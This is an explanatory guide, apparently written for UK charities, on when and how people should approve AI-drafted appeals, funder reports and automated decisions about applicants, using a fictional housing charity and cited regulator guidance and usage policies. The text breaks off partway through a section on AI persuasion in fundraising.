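# Human sign-off on AI-drafted communications and on automated decisions about people

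## What human sign-off means and when it comes up

Human sign-off means that a named person with the power to change or stop an AI system's output approves it before an organisation publishes it or acts on it. Charities, public bodies and similar organisations face the question of sign-off when a system drafts something that other people will read, such as a fundraising appeal, a report to a funder or a press statement, and when it produces a conclusion about a person that affects what that person receives, such as a grant or a place on a waiting list.

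AI-drafted communications and automated decisions about people need different checks because they go wrong in different ways. A reviewer can check most of a draft against records, such as whether a figure in an appeal matches the database. Records alone cannot settle whether one applicant needs help more urgently than another, because that is partly a judgement. A wrong figure in an appeal slightly misleads many readers, while a wrong conclusion about an applicant may leave that person without a home, and the applicant may never learn that a system was involved.

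AI-drafted content is text, images or audio that an AI system has wholly or partly produced for other people. An automated decision is a conclusion about a person that a system reaches by evaluating information about them. In charities and public services, these decisions typically concern triage (how urgent a case is), eligibility (whether a person qualifies for help) or prioritisation (in what order people get it). A decision is *solely automated* if no person was meaningfully involved in it, and *significant* if it affects someone legally or in a similarly serious way, for example by denying them a benefit, a job or housing. Meaningful human involvement means that someone with the ability, information and authority to change the decision reviews it before it takes effect. A caseworker who accepts a page of scores without opening the files is not meaningfully involved.

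Larkgate, a fictional housing charity, faces both situations. Its fundraisers use an AI system to draft email appeals and reports to a foundation that pays for part of the charity's work. The appeals fall under the Fundraising Regulator's guidance. Larkgate also runs a hardship fund for people at risk of losing their homes, which receives 1,200 applications a month. A scoring system ranks the applicants by urgency. The system is attractive because reading every application, at ten minutes each, would take 200 hours a month, more than one full-time job.

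### Why a fluent draft or a consistent score can be wrong

The drafting tool is a language model, which NatCen's *BSA 42 artificial intelligence* describes as a system trained on text data that generates natural-language-like responses to prompts. It adds one word or part of a word at a time, chosen from the continuations it calculates are likely given the instruction, any documents staff have supplied and the text so far.

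Suppose a Larkgate fundraiser asks the model for a winter appeal and supplies last year's newsletter but no current figures. Such appeals usually contain a sentence like "Last winter we kept 412 families in their homes," and the model may well write one with a number that nobody at Larkgate counted. This is a fabrication (often called a hallucination), which is a plausible but false statement, figure, quotation or reference. Readers can't spot it from the prose alone, because the same process generates true and false sentences. Many current tools can search an organisation's files before they write, which helps a good deal, but a draft can still put last year's total under this year's heading or merge two tenants' stories into one.

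A scoring system goes wrong differently. It turns each application into a set of values (rent arrears, number of children, date of the eviction notice), gives each value a weight and combines them into one number. Staff then sort people by that number or set a cut-off. Sometimes people choose the weights. In a system that learns from data, software finds the weights that best reproduce what happened in past cases, including the mistakes.

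Suppose Larkgate's caseworkers used to turn down people who were sleeping on friends' sofas because they had no landlord's letter. A system trained on those refusals will score such people low every time. If one applicant in twenty is in that position, 60 people a month get the same wrong answer. Caseworkers make mistakes too, but theirs are more likely to vary, since a colleague might decide the next case differently. Consistency is an advantage when the rule is right, but it also means that a bad rule affects everyone it applies to.

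*Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the same source of error, in which models that learn from historic patterns can entrench bias against particular groups. The ICO's audits of AI recruitment tools found some that inferred gender or ethnicity from names or application text without a proper basis. The assessment also warns of false positives in welfare, where a model wrongly flags legitimate claimants, who then face long reviews and interrupted income. HCR Law's *How charities are using AI* gives charities a similar example, the criticism of the Department for Work and Pensions over fraud-detection tools that showed bias by age, disability and nationality.

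### Before the effect, afterwards, or on request

Organisations often use "human oversight" for three different arrangements. Sign-off happens before the output has any effect. In monitoring, staff look at a sample of outputs, or at totals, afterwards and correct the system if they find a problem. Review on request starts when the person affected asks someone to look again. If the original decision was solely automated, this review is called human intervention, and UK data protection law gives people a right to it when the decision is significant.

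Only sign-off prevents the harm from the invented figure of 412 families. Monitoring would find the figure after supporters had read it and perhaps given money because of it, and Larkgate could then only publish a correction. Review on request hardly applies, since almost no reader could know the true number.

The hardship fund is less simple. A caseworker who must approve each refusal can stop the refusal of the applicant on a friend's sofa, if they open the file and see what the score missed. But a single refusal for lack of a landlord's letter looks reasonable. Sixty such refusals together look like a fault, and monitoring lets someone see them together. Review on request depends on the applicant knowing that there is something to challenge. The ICO notes that people often do not know when an organisation has used an automated decision, what data went into it or how it reached its result.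 An applicant with an eviction date next week may also have no time to wait for a second look. I would not treat approval, monitoring or review on request as a replacement for either of the others.

The value of sign-off depends on how carefully reviewers check the system's outputs, and two measures help to show this. The detection rate is the share of the system's wrong outputs that reviewers catch. The override rate is the share of all its recommendations that they change. Suppose Larkgate's system gets 100 of its 1,200 applications wrong in a month, and caseworkers correct 40 of those but also change 20 that were right. The detection rate is 40%, and the override rate is 60 in 1,200, or 5%. A low override rate can result from an excellent system or from automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong, so a manager who sees only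 the 5% cannot tell which is the cause.

### How common the two situations are

Most UK charities now use AI in some form. Zoe Amar, co-author of the annual Charity Digital Skills Report, put the share at 79% in an interview with Ballam (2026), published as *The Charity Digital Skills Report 2026*. The survey received a record 807 responses, according to its team's announcement in The Wheel's *New Publication* (2026). Charities that volunteer for a survey about digital skills are probably keener on technology than the rest, so the true share may be lower.

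Written policies lag behind. Nearly four in five large charities in the survey have an AI policy or are developing one, against just over a third of small ones, according to Charity Times' *‘Squeezed organisational finances’ biggest barrier to charities’ digital progress*. Civil Society's *Trust issues rise as charities’ AI adoption continues* reports that 36% of small charities "have" a policy, without mentioning policies in development, and that 44% of all charities take no action to manage AI risks. Weighting the Charity Times figures by the 570 small and 211 large charities that answered gives roughly 52% with no policy even in development. *Bridging the gap*, from the chartered accountants' body ICAEW, describes a very similar share, 51%, as lacking a formal policy. So the 51% probably leaves out charities still drafting a policy, and probably well under half of charities have a finished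 one.

A survey by Blackbaud, which sells software to charities, found a similar pattern. It had 380 respondents, mostly from the largest charities. According to Charity Times' *Nine in ten charities using AI but few exploring its ‘true potential’*, 91% use AI, up from 77% in 2025 and 57% the year before, while 30% have a policy, up from 16% and 6% in the same years.

Much of this use is drafting. Charity Excellence's *Future Charity Part 1* (2026) lists bids, communications and data analysis among the everyday uses, and adds that much of the activity is informal and that trustees often do not know about it. A board cannot require sign-off for drafts it does not know exist. The organisation's evidence includes a March 2026 survey of just over 220 charity respondents, described in its *Future Charity Report April 2026* (2026), so it is better for describing these uses than for measuring how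 common they are.

The best adoption figures for automated decisions cover businesses. According to the ICO assessment, 1% of UK businesses, and 10% of large ones, used automated decision-making in 2024. The 1% comes from the government's *UK Business Data Survey 2024* (2024), whose interviews ran from October 2023 to February 2024, and it describes only businesses that handle digitised data. The *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026) covered 4,450 businesses between October 2025 and January 2026. Of those that handle digitised data, 41% use AI, and 5% of these AI users report automated decision-making, which works out at about 2% of businesses with digitised data. By comparison, 21% of businesses with digitised data use AI to summarise or collect in-house information or to draft reports and correspondence, which makes these uses about ten times as common as automated decisions. The apparent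 rise in automated decision-making from 1% to 2% means little, because only AI users were asked about it in the later survey.

These figures are also low because both surveys count only decisions made without human involvement. The ICO observes that many organisations label their systems "decision support" because a person remains somewhere in the process. It cites government research in which 84% of AI adopters say they check automated outputs and only 2% report no oversight. Both percentages are self-reported. If Larkgate's caseworkers approved every score without reading it, the charity could sincerely but wrongly answer that it makes no solely automated decisions.

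Public bodies use such systems more widely. The UK government's algorithmic transparency register listed more than 100 tools in November 2025, including tools for welfare fraud detection, child maintenance compliance and risk scoring in Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The register covers tools that significantly influence decisions with public effect and tools that deal directly with the public, so it is not a count of solely automated decisions either.

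### What the public thinks

The ICO assessment also states that 91% of UK adults are concerned about computers making important decisions without human input, but its source does not support that. The figure comes from *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), a tracker survey by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and describes a sample of 200 people with very low digital engagement, interviewed by telephone in July and August 2024. The survey also questioned a demographically representative online sample of 4,947 adults. Their most common worry about data, that organisations do not hold it securely, reached 57%, so concern about decisions without human input cannot have been near 91% in that group. Some of the gap may come from the difference in method, and DSIT advises caution in comparing the telephone and online answers.

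Many people still want a human involved. NatCen's *How does public feel about artificial intelligence (AI)* reports on a random-probability panel from October and November 2024, which is a much sounder basis for a national figure. It found that 31% of adults preferred humans to make and explain decisions, a preference that grew with age. Many also thought humans should share responsibility with AI for decisions it contributes to, especially in justice and welfare. YouGov's polling comes closest to sign-off in the strict sense, finding that 72% of Britons would never trust AI to act on their behalf without prior approval for each action.

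People apply a similar standard to charities. Drawing on other research, Charity Excellence's *AI Future Charity Report Part 1 April 2026* (2026) reports that about a third of the public is positive about charities' use of AI, a quarter is negative, and the rest are unsure. Acceptance is highest where AI supports efficiency or protects funds, and lower where it replaces human judgement or makes decisions about people. In CharityJob's *AI in Job Applications 2026* (2026), 84% of candidates said they would rather have a recruiter than an AI system review their application.

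People accept AI drafting more readily than automated decisions about people, but they still have concerns. DSIT (2026) surveyed 30,698 adults between November 2025 and March 2026 and found that writing or editing documents was the most common use of generative AI, at 58% of users who answered online. In the full sample, 74% were concerned that information from AI might be inaccurate.

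## Deciding which uses of AI need a person's approval

An organisation that uses AI for dozens of tasks has to decide which of them need sign-off. It can use five questions to sort the tasks by what the output will do and to whom. Sorting them by tool doesn't work, because the same language model can correct a typing error and draft a refusal of help.

1. Does the output reach anyone outside the organisation, or feed into something that affects them? If not, the member of staff who uses it can check it, and it needs no sign-off.
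2. Does it affect what a particular person receives, how soon they receive it, or their safety? If so, someone approves each case before the output takes effect.
3. For everything else, how bad is the worst error that could plausibly occur?
4. Could the organisation undo that error before it does much harm?
5. Would anyone notice the error and report it?

If the worst error is minor, reversible and easy to notice, a person can approve the template or settings once and check a sample afterwards. Otherwise, a person should approve each item, though an identical email to 20,000 supporters counts as one item. If a task needs item-by-item approval but there is no time for it, as in a live chat, the system should not do that task unattended.

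Question 2 is wider than the legal test for a significant decision, so staff can sort a task without first settling a legal question. The one exception is an output that gives someone everything they asked for and leaves nobody else worse off, such as a place on an online course with no limit on numbers. In that case, a person can approve the rule once instead of approving each output.

People tend to skip the fifth question. A donor whose name is wrong in an email will often write back the same day, but no donor would write back about the invented figure of 412 families in Larkgate's winter appeal.

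### The questions applied to Larkgate

| Task | Approval before it takes effect | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spelling check on an internal note | None | It reaches no outsider and affects nobody's case |
| Thank-you email for an ordinary gift | Template once, then a sample | The donor will notice a wrong name or amount, and an apology repairs it |
| Website chatbot giving opening hours | The set of answers once, then a sample | A wrong answer may waste a journey, but the visitor finds out and can ring |
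| Email appeal with figures | The final text | Readers can't spot a false figure, and some will give money because of it |
| Report to the foundation | Each report | A false result could cost Larkgate the grant, and may stay hidden for a year |
| Summary of an applicant's file | Caseworker checks it against the file | A missing fact can change the decision, and the summary gives no sign of the gap |
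| Filter that closes incomplete applications | Each closure | The applicant gets nothing, possibly because of a misread attachment |
| Ranked waiting list for the hardship fund | Every place, including the lowest | A low place can mean eviction before help arrives |
| Full award from the hardship fund | Each award | The fund is limited, so a wrong award takes money from another applicant |
| Refusal letter | The decision, then the letter | A correct refusal can still go out with the wrong reason or appeal deadline |
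| Chatbot for people in crisis | Each reply, by a trained person, or no chatbot | An error could cost a life, and the person harmed may never report it |

Small changes can move a task to a different row. A thank-you for a gift in memory of someone who has died should get individual approval, because a mistakenly cheerful message would hurt the donor and an apology would not fully repair the harm. The ordinary thank-you email also moves if the model writes each one from the donor's record, because there is no longer a template to approve. Larkgate should reclassify a task whenever the tool, the data or the use of the output changes.

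### Decisions that are easy to miss

A refusal letter is clearly a decision, but other outputs settle a person's case without looking like decisions, and staff may describe them as administration. An organization can find these outputs by asking what happens to the person if nobody takes further action after the system produces its output. If the person waits, drops out or gets less, the output is in effect the decision.

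Ranking is the most common example. Suppose Larkgate's caseworkers start at the top of the monthly list of 1,200 applicants and have time to open 300 files. They approve or refuse each one with care. The system's ranking, rather than a member of staff, determined that the other 900 people would get no help that month.

Errors in such a list also collect in the files nobody opens. The 60 wrongly scored applicants on friends' sofas are probably all among the unopened 900, so the caseworkers' override rate, measured on the top 300, would not reveal the fault. Opening the remaining files would take another 150 hours a month. A random sample of 45 would take seven and a half hours and would include about three of the 60 on average, with a 96% chance of at least one. If reviewers write down why each sampled person scored low, they have a fair chance of seeing the pattern within a month or two.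 But the sample is monitoring, not sign-off, and it would leave most of the 60 wrongly scored that month. If Larkgate can't open every file, it should at least record that the system alone placed the people in the unopened files, and not count them as cases that staff have reviewed.

A filter removes people from the list altogether. Software that closes applications with a missing document, merges suspected duplicates or sends messages to a junk folder can end a case before a caseworker knows it exists. If an eligibility checker on Larkgate's website wrongly rules visitors out, most will leave without applying, and the charity will have no application to sample. It can test the checker with invented cases whose right answer it knows, and can let people apply whatever result they get.

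A caseworker who relies on an AI case summary may make a decision based on the wrong facts. For example, the summary of a 12-page file might cover the arrears, the children and the landlord's letter but omit a court hearing next Thursday, which is mentioned on page nine. The caseworker could then put the case in the routine pile, despite having the authority to change anything. Human approval helps only if the caseworker also checks the original documents for facts that could change the decision, such as dates, income and risks to safety. Giving a page number for each fact in the summary makes this faster, but page numbers don't help the caseworker find facts the summary left out.

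### Approving everything or approving in proportion to risk

Some organisations require a person to approve every AI output instead of deciding which uses need approval. The rule is easy to explain and audit, and nobody can mistakenly exempt a dangerous task. It suits a small charity that produces a few drafts a week.

Having a person approve every AI output takes more staff time as volume grows. Suppose Larkgate sends 3,000 thank-you emails a month and each takes one minute to check, for a total of 50 hours. If 1% of the emails contain a mistake, perfect checking prevents 30 awkward messages. In the same 50 hours, caseworkers could read 300 of the 900 unread applications and find about 20 of the 60 people whom the system wrongly scored low. Approving everything also gives reviewers a long run of harmless items, which makes it harder to stay alert for a harmful one.

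Matching the level of approval to the risk saves reviewers' time, but the organisation has to classify tasks correctly and accept some errors in those it rates lowest-risk. The worst failure occurs when a task is rated harmless and its output is later put to a riskier use. For example, a summary written for a team meeting may need no sign-off until a manager starts using it to decide who gets a home visit.

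James, writing as a board member of the UK's Fundraising Regulator, calls for "proportionate human oversight" in *New guidance to support charities using AI in fundraising*. He also wants someone to check that every piece of AI-generated content is accurate, fair and legal before a charity uses it. These recommendations are consistent if all content is checked and proportionality determines how thorough each check is. On that reading, approving a fixed thank-you template would satisfy the guidance, but checking a sample of emails after they are sent probably would not if a model wrote each one separately.

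Proportionate review is the better choice for most organisations that have more outputs than they have time to read, provided that every new or unsorted use starts with a person approving each item and moves to lighter review only after a named person has answered the five questions.

### Systems that act without live approval

Chatbots, agents and systems that send mass personalised emails produce output faster than anyone can approve it. People can still approve limits on what these systems do, but that protects the public only as long as the systems stay within them.

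The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa, whose designers had written its replies in advance. Tessa didn't need live approval in that form, because people had already read everything it could send. Cass, the company that ran the software, later added generative AI, which allowed Tessa to produce sentences nobody had read. In May 2023 the activist Sharon Maxwell published advice she had received from Tessa, which included counting calories and aiming for a daily calorie deficit. This can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. NEDA, which was also closing its human helpline, withdrew the chatbot within days.

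Current models are much better than those of 2023 at recognising a person at risk, so the case is weak evidence of how often a chatbot would make that mistake now. It is still relevant because a supplier's upgrade had made the earlier approval worthless, and a member of the public found the problem. A charity can require its supplier to give notice of any change to the model or its features, and can rerun its test conversations before the new version goes live. It also needs to give users a way to reach a person during staffed hours.

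Mass personalised email allows a simpler solution. Suppose Larkgate wants a different opening paragraph for each of 20,000 supporters. Reading them all at one minute each would take 333 hours. If the model drafts 12 paragraphs, one for each of 12 groups, a fundraiser can approve them all in a quarter of an hour, and ordinary software can insert the right one in each email. The emails become a little less personal, but a fundraiser has read every opening paragraph that goes out.

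An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by operating other software, for example by reading an inbox, updating a case record and sending a reply. Approving every step would defeat the purpose of using an agent, so it makes sense to require sign-off for steps that affect outsiders or that staff cannot reverse, such as sending, paying, deleting and closing a case. Larkgate should enforce this through the agent's account permissions, because an agent that is only instructed not to send email may misread the instruction. If its account has no permission to send, it can only leave drafts for a person.

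UK data protection law makes no exception for AI agents. When the ICO opened a call for evidence on them on October 8, 2026, its representative Richard Nevinson said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The ICO warned that companies remain responsible for protecting personal data when the technology acts by itself (Hodge, 2026, *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*).

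The call for evidence is not binding. According to Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, it sets out the ICO's expectations on six themes, including accountability and automated decision-making. The responses will inform a statutory code, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law. ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on November 13, still listed the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* lists four things for organisations to consider when agents make decisions about people: how the decisions affect them, how to tell them about the automation, how they can contest a decision, and how a human can meaningfully intervene. Larkgate would need to address all four before using an agent for the hardship fund.

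### What Anthropic and OpenAI require of their customers

AI developers set their own conditions on human review, which a charity accepts by using their products. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced the company's current rules on October 8, effective November 12, 2026. The rules extend to people who use products built on Anthropic's model Claude, so they could bind Larkgate through its case-management software even if it has never dealt with Anthropic. Larkgate should ask each supplier which model its product uses.

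Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists 11 high-risk areas in which a qualified person "must meaningfully review" the model's recommendation, "with the authority to change or modify it", before the customer gives it to an individual as advice or uses it to implement a decision. The reviewer must have the "training or experience to evaluate the output in that field", and a licence where the law requires one. The customer must also tell the individual that AI was involved.

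Several of the areas matter to charities, including ranking rental applications, screening job candidates, setting triage or waiting-list priority in healthcare, and determining eligibility for "government benefits, assistance, or essential services". It is unclear whether a charity's own hardship grant counts as "assistance", and Larkgate would be wise to assume that it does. In the legal area, a housing charity's chatbot may explain how eviction notices work in general, but a qualified person must review any advice about a tenant's own notice before the chatbot gives it. The rule also covers assessing someone's mental health, so in practice a crisis chatbot may not do this unattended.

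The policy leaves some gaps that the five questions cover. It exempts internal summaries that are not the final recommendation, even though a caseworker may rely on one completely. It also exempts fixed formulas in which the model exercises no judgement about the individual. Where the law allows, customers may grant a public benefit in full without prior review, but not a reduced amount. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that automatically generated content for publication is no longer on the high-risk list, although the previous version required human review and disclosure for it. For its appeals, Larkgate must look to the Fundraising Regulator instead.

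In another respect, the rules have widened. Anthropic's *Usage Policy update* from August 2025 limited the high-risk requirements to consumer-facing outputs, so a ranking that only caseworkers saw could arguably have been exempt. The current requirements apply once a recommendation is used to implement a decision, regardless of who sees the recommendation.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective November 20, 2026, forbid "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". Such actions include decisions, transactions and submissions that "materially affect a person's rights, safety, access to essential services" or other important interests. The sensitive areas include housing, employment, medical matters and essential government services, but the list is open-ended, so the rule would cover a grant that prevents an eviction. A November 2025 copy of the policies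 used "decisions" instead of "actions". The new wording is better suited to agents, which can harm someone by submitting a form or cancelling a payment without making a decision in the ordinary sense. OpenAI's *Using Operator in line with our policies*, a separate page for the company's own agent, also prohibits automated decisions in sensitive domains "without human involvement".

OpenAI does not define human review, while Anthropic specifies who must do it, when, and with what authority. A charity that uses both companies' models can meet their requirements by applying Anthropic's standard of review to the broader range of actions that OpenAI's rules cover.

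Some uses of AI are prohibited even if a person approves them. OpenAI prohibits evaluating or classifying people by their social behaviour or personal traits, and Anthropic prohibits scoring people's trustworthiness without notice or consent. If Larkgate asked a model to rate how honest each applicant seemed, that would be a breach even if a caseworker signed the rating.

### What binds the customer and what the model does

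These policies place the duty on the customer. The charity can lose access to the model if it breaches them, and Anthropic may now act on a suspected breach. Neither policy gives a refused applicant a way to have the charity's decision changed, or guarantees that the model will decline a request that breaks the rules.

The model's behaviour depends on its training, and developers publish separate guidelines for that. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" that determines whose instructions the model should follow when instructions conflict, and says that a model acting as an agent should carefully control real-world side effects. In the October 27, 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells the model to obey users and developers except in specific categories that call for refusal or a safer answer. To limit harm from its own mistakes, the model should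 express uncertainty, stay within bounds and give users "the information they need to make their own informed decisions".

If a Larkgate caseworker pastes in 20 applications and asks who should get a grant, a model that follows these guidelines will probably answer, and may note missing facts and advise a check. The model usually has no information about whether the caseworker will open the files or just copy the answer into 20 letters. Getting a ranking from the model is therefore no evidence that the charity may act on it without review. Larkgate has to build the approval step into its own process, for example by having the case system hold every letter until a named caseworker releases it.

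## Checking AI-drafted appeals, funder reports and public statements

Because a false sentence in an AI draft can read as well as a true one, reviewers have to compare the draft with the database, the case file, the consent form or the terms of the grant. At Larkgate, the check could have six steps:

1. **Facts.** The fundraiser who produced the draft marks every fact, figure, quotation and reference and notes a source for each.
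2. **People.** The caseworker who knows the person described confirms the details and the person's permission.
3. **Fairness, tone and pressure.** A colleague who had no part in the draft reads it as a recipient would.
4. **Images, rights and legality.** The communications manager checks these and takes legal advice where needed.
5. **Approval.** A named manager approves the final version. This could be the head of fundraising for an appeal, the manager responsible for the grant for a funder report, and the chief executive for a public statement.
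6. **Later edits.** Anyone who changes the approved text sends the change back to that manager.

This order saves work, since there is no point improving the tone of a story the tenant never agreed to share. In a very small charity, one person can do the first four steps, but someone else, if necessary a trustee, should approve the result. The person who wrote the prompt knows what the draft was supposed to contain and can easily read that into it.

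### Why drafts fail, and how often

Most fabrications, like the figure of 412 families, are details that such texts normally contain but that nobody supplied. In a press statement, this could be a quotation from the chief executive. References are particularly easy to fabricate because they follow a fixed pattern of author, title, publisher and year, so an invented one looks complete.

The details a model invents in stories about beneficiaries are often small. Larkgate's file on a tenant may record her children, her arrears and a hearing date. An appeal normally also includes a name, a moment of despair and some grateful words, all of which the model can make up. Each addition may seem harmless, but the finished appeal then describes a woman Larkgate never helped.

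False claims about money are more serious because they are promises. Phrases like "£30 pays for" and "every penny goes to" are common in fundraising, so a model can write them without any information from the charity's accounts. The Fundraising Regulator's *Code of Fundraising Practice* (2025) bars charities from claiming that they will use a donation for a restricted purpose, such as helping a particular child, if they may use the money for something else. People make this mistake without AI too. Mondaq's *Fundraising Regulator issues investigation report* describes the regulator's finding that Anaphylaxis UK had misled donors to a memorial fund and had not used their money for its intended purpose.

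The rate of such errors depends on the model, the task and the documents supplied, so a rate published for one combination is a poor guide to another. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used an automated fact-checker on text conversations in which people and six AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, argued for UK policies. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

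Even a low error rate adds up over a whole draft. Suppose an appeal makes 12 checkable claims and each has a 2% chance of being wrong, a rate assumed here for illustration. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 12 claims are right is 0.98¹², or 78.5%, so about 21.5% of such drafts contain at least one error. For funder reports with 60 claims, the share with at least one error rises to about 70%. Real errors often cluster, because one wrong spreadsheet can spoil several figures. Clustering means that fewer drafts have errors, but the drafts affected have more of them.

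If checkers catch four errors in five, the share of appeals with an error falls from 21.5% to 4.7%. The share of 60-claim reports with an error falls only to 21%, so a checked report would contain an error about as often as an unchecked appeal. A long report therefore needs a more thorough check or fewer claims.

Larkgate can estimate its own error rate by counting the claims it checks and the errors it finds. Twelve errors in 600 claims would be 2%. Finding no errors at first proves little, since even with a true rate of 2% there is about a 5% chance of finding none in the first 150 claims. The count also leaves out errors the checkers missed.

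### What the Fundraising Regulator asks for

The Fundraising Regulator's *Guidance for using artificial intelligence in fundraising*, published in December 2025, states that UK charities should have a person check the "accuracy, fairness and legality" of all AI-generated content before they use it for fundraising. Where proportionate to the risk, they should also record their checks and decisions, which will help them answer a complaint or an investigation. For uses without immediate human oversight, such as chatbots, they need measures to monitor and audit the system.

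The check covers all AI content, however short or routine, but the wording on proportion allows the record of the check to vary in detail. For an appeal, Larkgate could file the approved text with its sources, the checkers' names, the date and any changes they made. For a thank-you template, one line in a log would be enough.

The Fundraising Regulator's guidance does not specify who should check or how. The regulator's *Artificial intelligence (AI) policy* for its own staff is more precise, and requires an authorised staff member to review and approve any work produced with AI. *Mechanical minds in charity fundraising* (Dalley, Brock and James, 2026), a law firm's reading of the guidance, suggests releasing AI-generated material to the public only after a human check. It adds that this makes the material easier to trace in an audit, which is useful because nobody can fully reconstruct how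 the model produced it.

The Code is not legally binding, but the regulator investigates complaints, usually publishes its findings when a charity has broken the Code, and can ask a registered charity to remove the Fundraising Badge from its materials. The charity is also responsible for AI content an agency produces on its behalf. A press statement that does not ask for support is outside the guidance, but Larkgate should check it the same way because it can contain the same errors.

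In September 2026, the regulator addressed consultants and companies that advise charities on AI or sell it to them. Winyard, in *Support and advice for fundraisers should reflect our AI guidance*, wrote that they are "strongly encouraged" to reflect the guidance in their own resources, because advice that leaves it out may be incomplete or even incompatible with the Code. UK Fundraising's *Regulator tells AI advisers and suppliers to reflect its guidance too* says suppliers are "expected" to do this, which is stronger than Winyard's wording, and notes that the regulator has set out no formal way to make them comply. Larkgate can ask a supplier how its product reflects the guidance, but a good answer does not replace the charity's own check.

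Charity Excellence's *Fundraising AI Compliance Action Plan* turns the guidance into a list of 13 tasks, with columns for who does each one, when, and whether it is done. The list is useful for setting up the process, but it covers the organisation as a whole, so Larkgate would still need to check each draft.

### Tracing facts, figures and references

The fundraiser should note the source of every claim, down to the page or database query, and remove any claim that has none. Last year's newsletter or another model's answer is not good enough, because either may be wrong. A figure can match the record and still be wrong in context, so the fundraiser should also check what it counts and the period it covers. For example, a draft might say that 300 households received grants when 300 grants went to 250 households. If the draft cites a document, the fundraiser should open it and confirm that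 it supports the sentence.

AI can help list the factual claims in a draft. Hackenburg and colleagues used software that extracted the claims from each message and then checked them by web search. Larkgate could automate the extraction in the same way, but a web search can't confirm a figure that exists only in Larkgate's database. Staff should also avoid pasting case files into a public chatbot when checking claims, since the Fundraising Regulator recommends keeping non-public information out of such tools.

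A report by the consulting firm Deloitte Australia shows what happens when checking fails. The report, on a system of penalties for jobseekers called the Targeted Compliance Framework, was for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) and cost A$440,000, or about US$290,000 according to Paoli (2025). Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, found that it contained three nonexistent academic references and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. A corrected version deleted more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes.

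An outside welfare academic raised concerns about "a significant number of errors" in the report, starting with works it attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, according to a media enquiry released by DEWR. After the Australian Financial Review published the story in August 2025, the Department of Finance asked Deloitte about the footnotes. Deloitte agreed to refund part of the fee, then apologised to DEWR in October (Deloitte, 2025).

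Searching a library catalogue for the cited works and the judgment for the quotation would have exposed the errors. At five minutes each, 100 references take a little over eight hours to check, which is not long for a report at that price. DEWR could also have caught the problem before it published the report. If 12 out of 100 references are false, someone who looks up ten at random has about a 74% chance of finding at least one of them. A charity that commissions an evaluation can check ten references in under an hour.

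### Confirming the people described

Under the Fundraising Regulator's Code, a charity must be able to show that its case studies represent real situations, and must make it clear if it has changed any details. It also needs clear and informed permission from anyone who could be identified. If the person has died, the charity must take all reasonable steps to get permission from the estate.

Neighbours could recognise a tenant from her street, her children's ages and the date of her eviction hearing, even if her name is removed. The caseworker should check the whole description and confirm that the tenant's permission covers this use, since a tenant who agreed to appear in a report to the foundation has not necessarily agreed to appear in an email to 20,000 people. Ideally, the caseworker would also show her the final wording, because the model may have changed her story since she agreed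 to share it. Fundraisers can make the caseworker's job easier by telling the model to leave a marked gap wherever the file lacks a name or quotation.

### Reading for fairness, tone and pressure

The colleague who reads for fairness checks how the draft portrays the people Larkgate helps. *Artificial intelligence and fundraising ethics* (Koshy, 2024), edited for the fundraising think tank Rogare, warns that AI-generated stories may repeat or worsen biases in how charities depict beneficiaries. An accurate draft could still present tenants as helpless or to blame for their debts. Someone who has used a housing charity is well placed to notice this.

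Tone matters most when readers are distressed. On February 16, 2023, an office at Vanderbilt University's Peabody College in Tennessee emailed its community about a fatal shooting at Michigan State University. The email ended with a note that ChatGPT had written it, according to The Vanderbilt Hustler's *Peabody EDI Office responds to MSU shooting with email written using ChatGPT* (2023). The text referred to "recent Michigan shootings", although only one had occurred. The Week's *Vanderbilt University apologizes for using ChatGPT to pen 'disgusting' email* noted that the email also did not mention any Vanderbilt services that students could contact for support. An associate dean apologised the next day, and two associate deans stepped back from their duties during a review, according to BestColleges' *Vanderbilt Apologizes For ChatGPT-Generated Email About Michigan State Shooting*.

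A fact check would have corrected the plural, and a colleague who read the email as a frightened student would probably have noticed the missing contacts. Neither check would have addressed the main objection of the students who spoke to the newspaper, which was that officials had used software to express sympathy at all. Before anyone uses AI to draft condolences or a personal apology, the manager should decide whether a person ought to write the message instead.

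Anyone checking an appeal for pressure has to consider readers whom the charity can't identify. Among 20,000 supporters, some will be recently bereaved, in debt or easily confused. The Fundraising Regulator's *Donors in vulnerable circumstances* warns charities never to exploit donors' trust, and notes that the way a charity communicates can leave anyone unable to make an informed decision. It also tells charities not to assume that people are vulnerable because of their age or a disability. Larkgate therefore has to make the text safe for everyone who receives it, rather than just remove older supporters from the mailing list.

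The Code prohibits "undue pressure" without listing every form of it. In *Fundraising Regulator publishes a new Code of Fundraising Practice*, Willis quotes a rule against fundraisers' behaviour that is "dishonest or manipulative or tries to make potential donors feel guilty". The rule is also a good test for a written appeal. The colleague can look for false deadlines, repeated requests and sentences that blame the reader for what will happen if they don't give.

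### What AI's success at raising money means for the check

AI can be very good at getting people to donate. In one experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned 2,888 people to a text conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, one of 18 professional canvassers, or an AI that chatted about an unrelated topic. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. After the conversation, participants chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the same charity, earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes.

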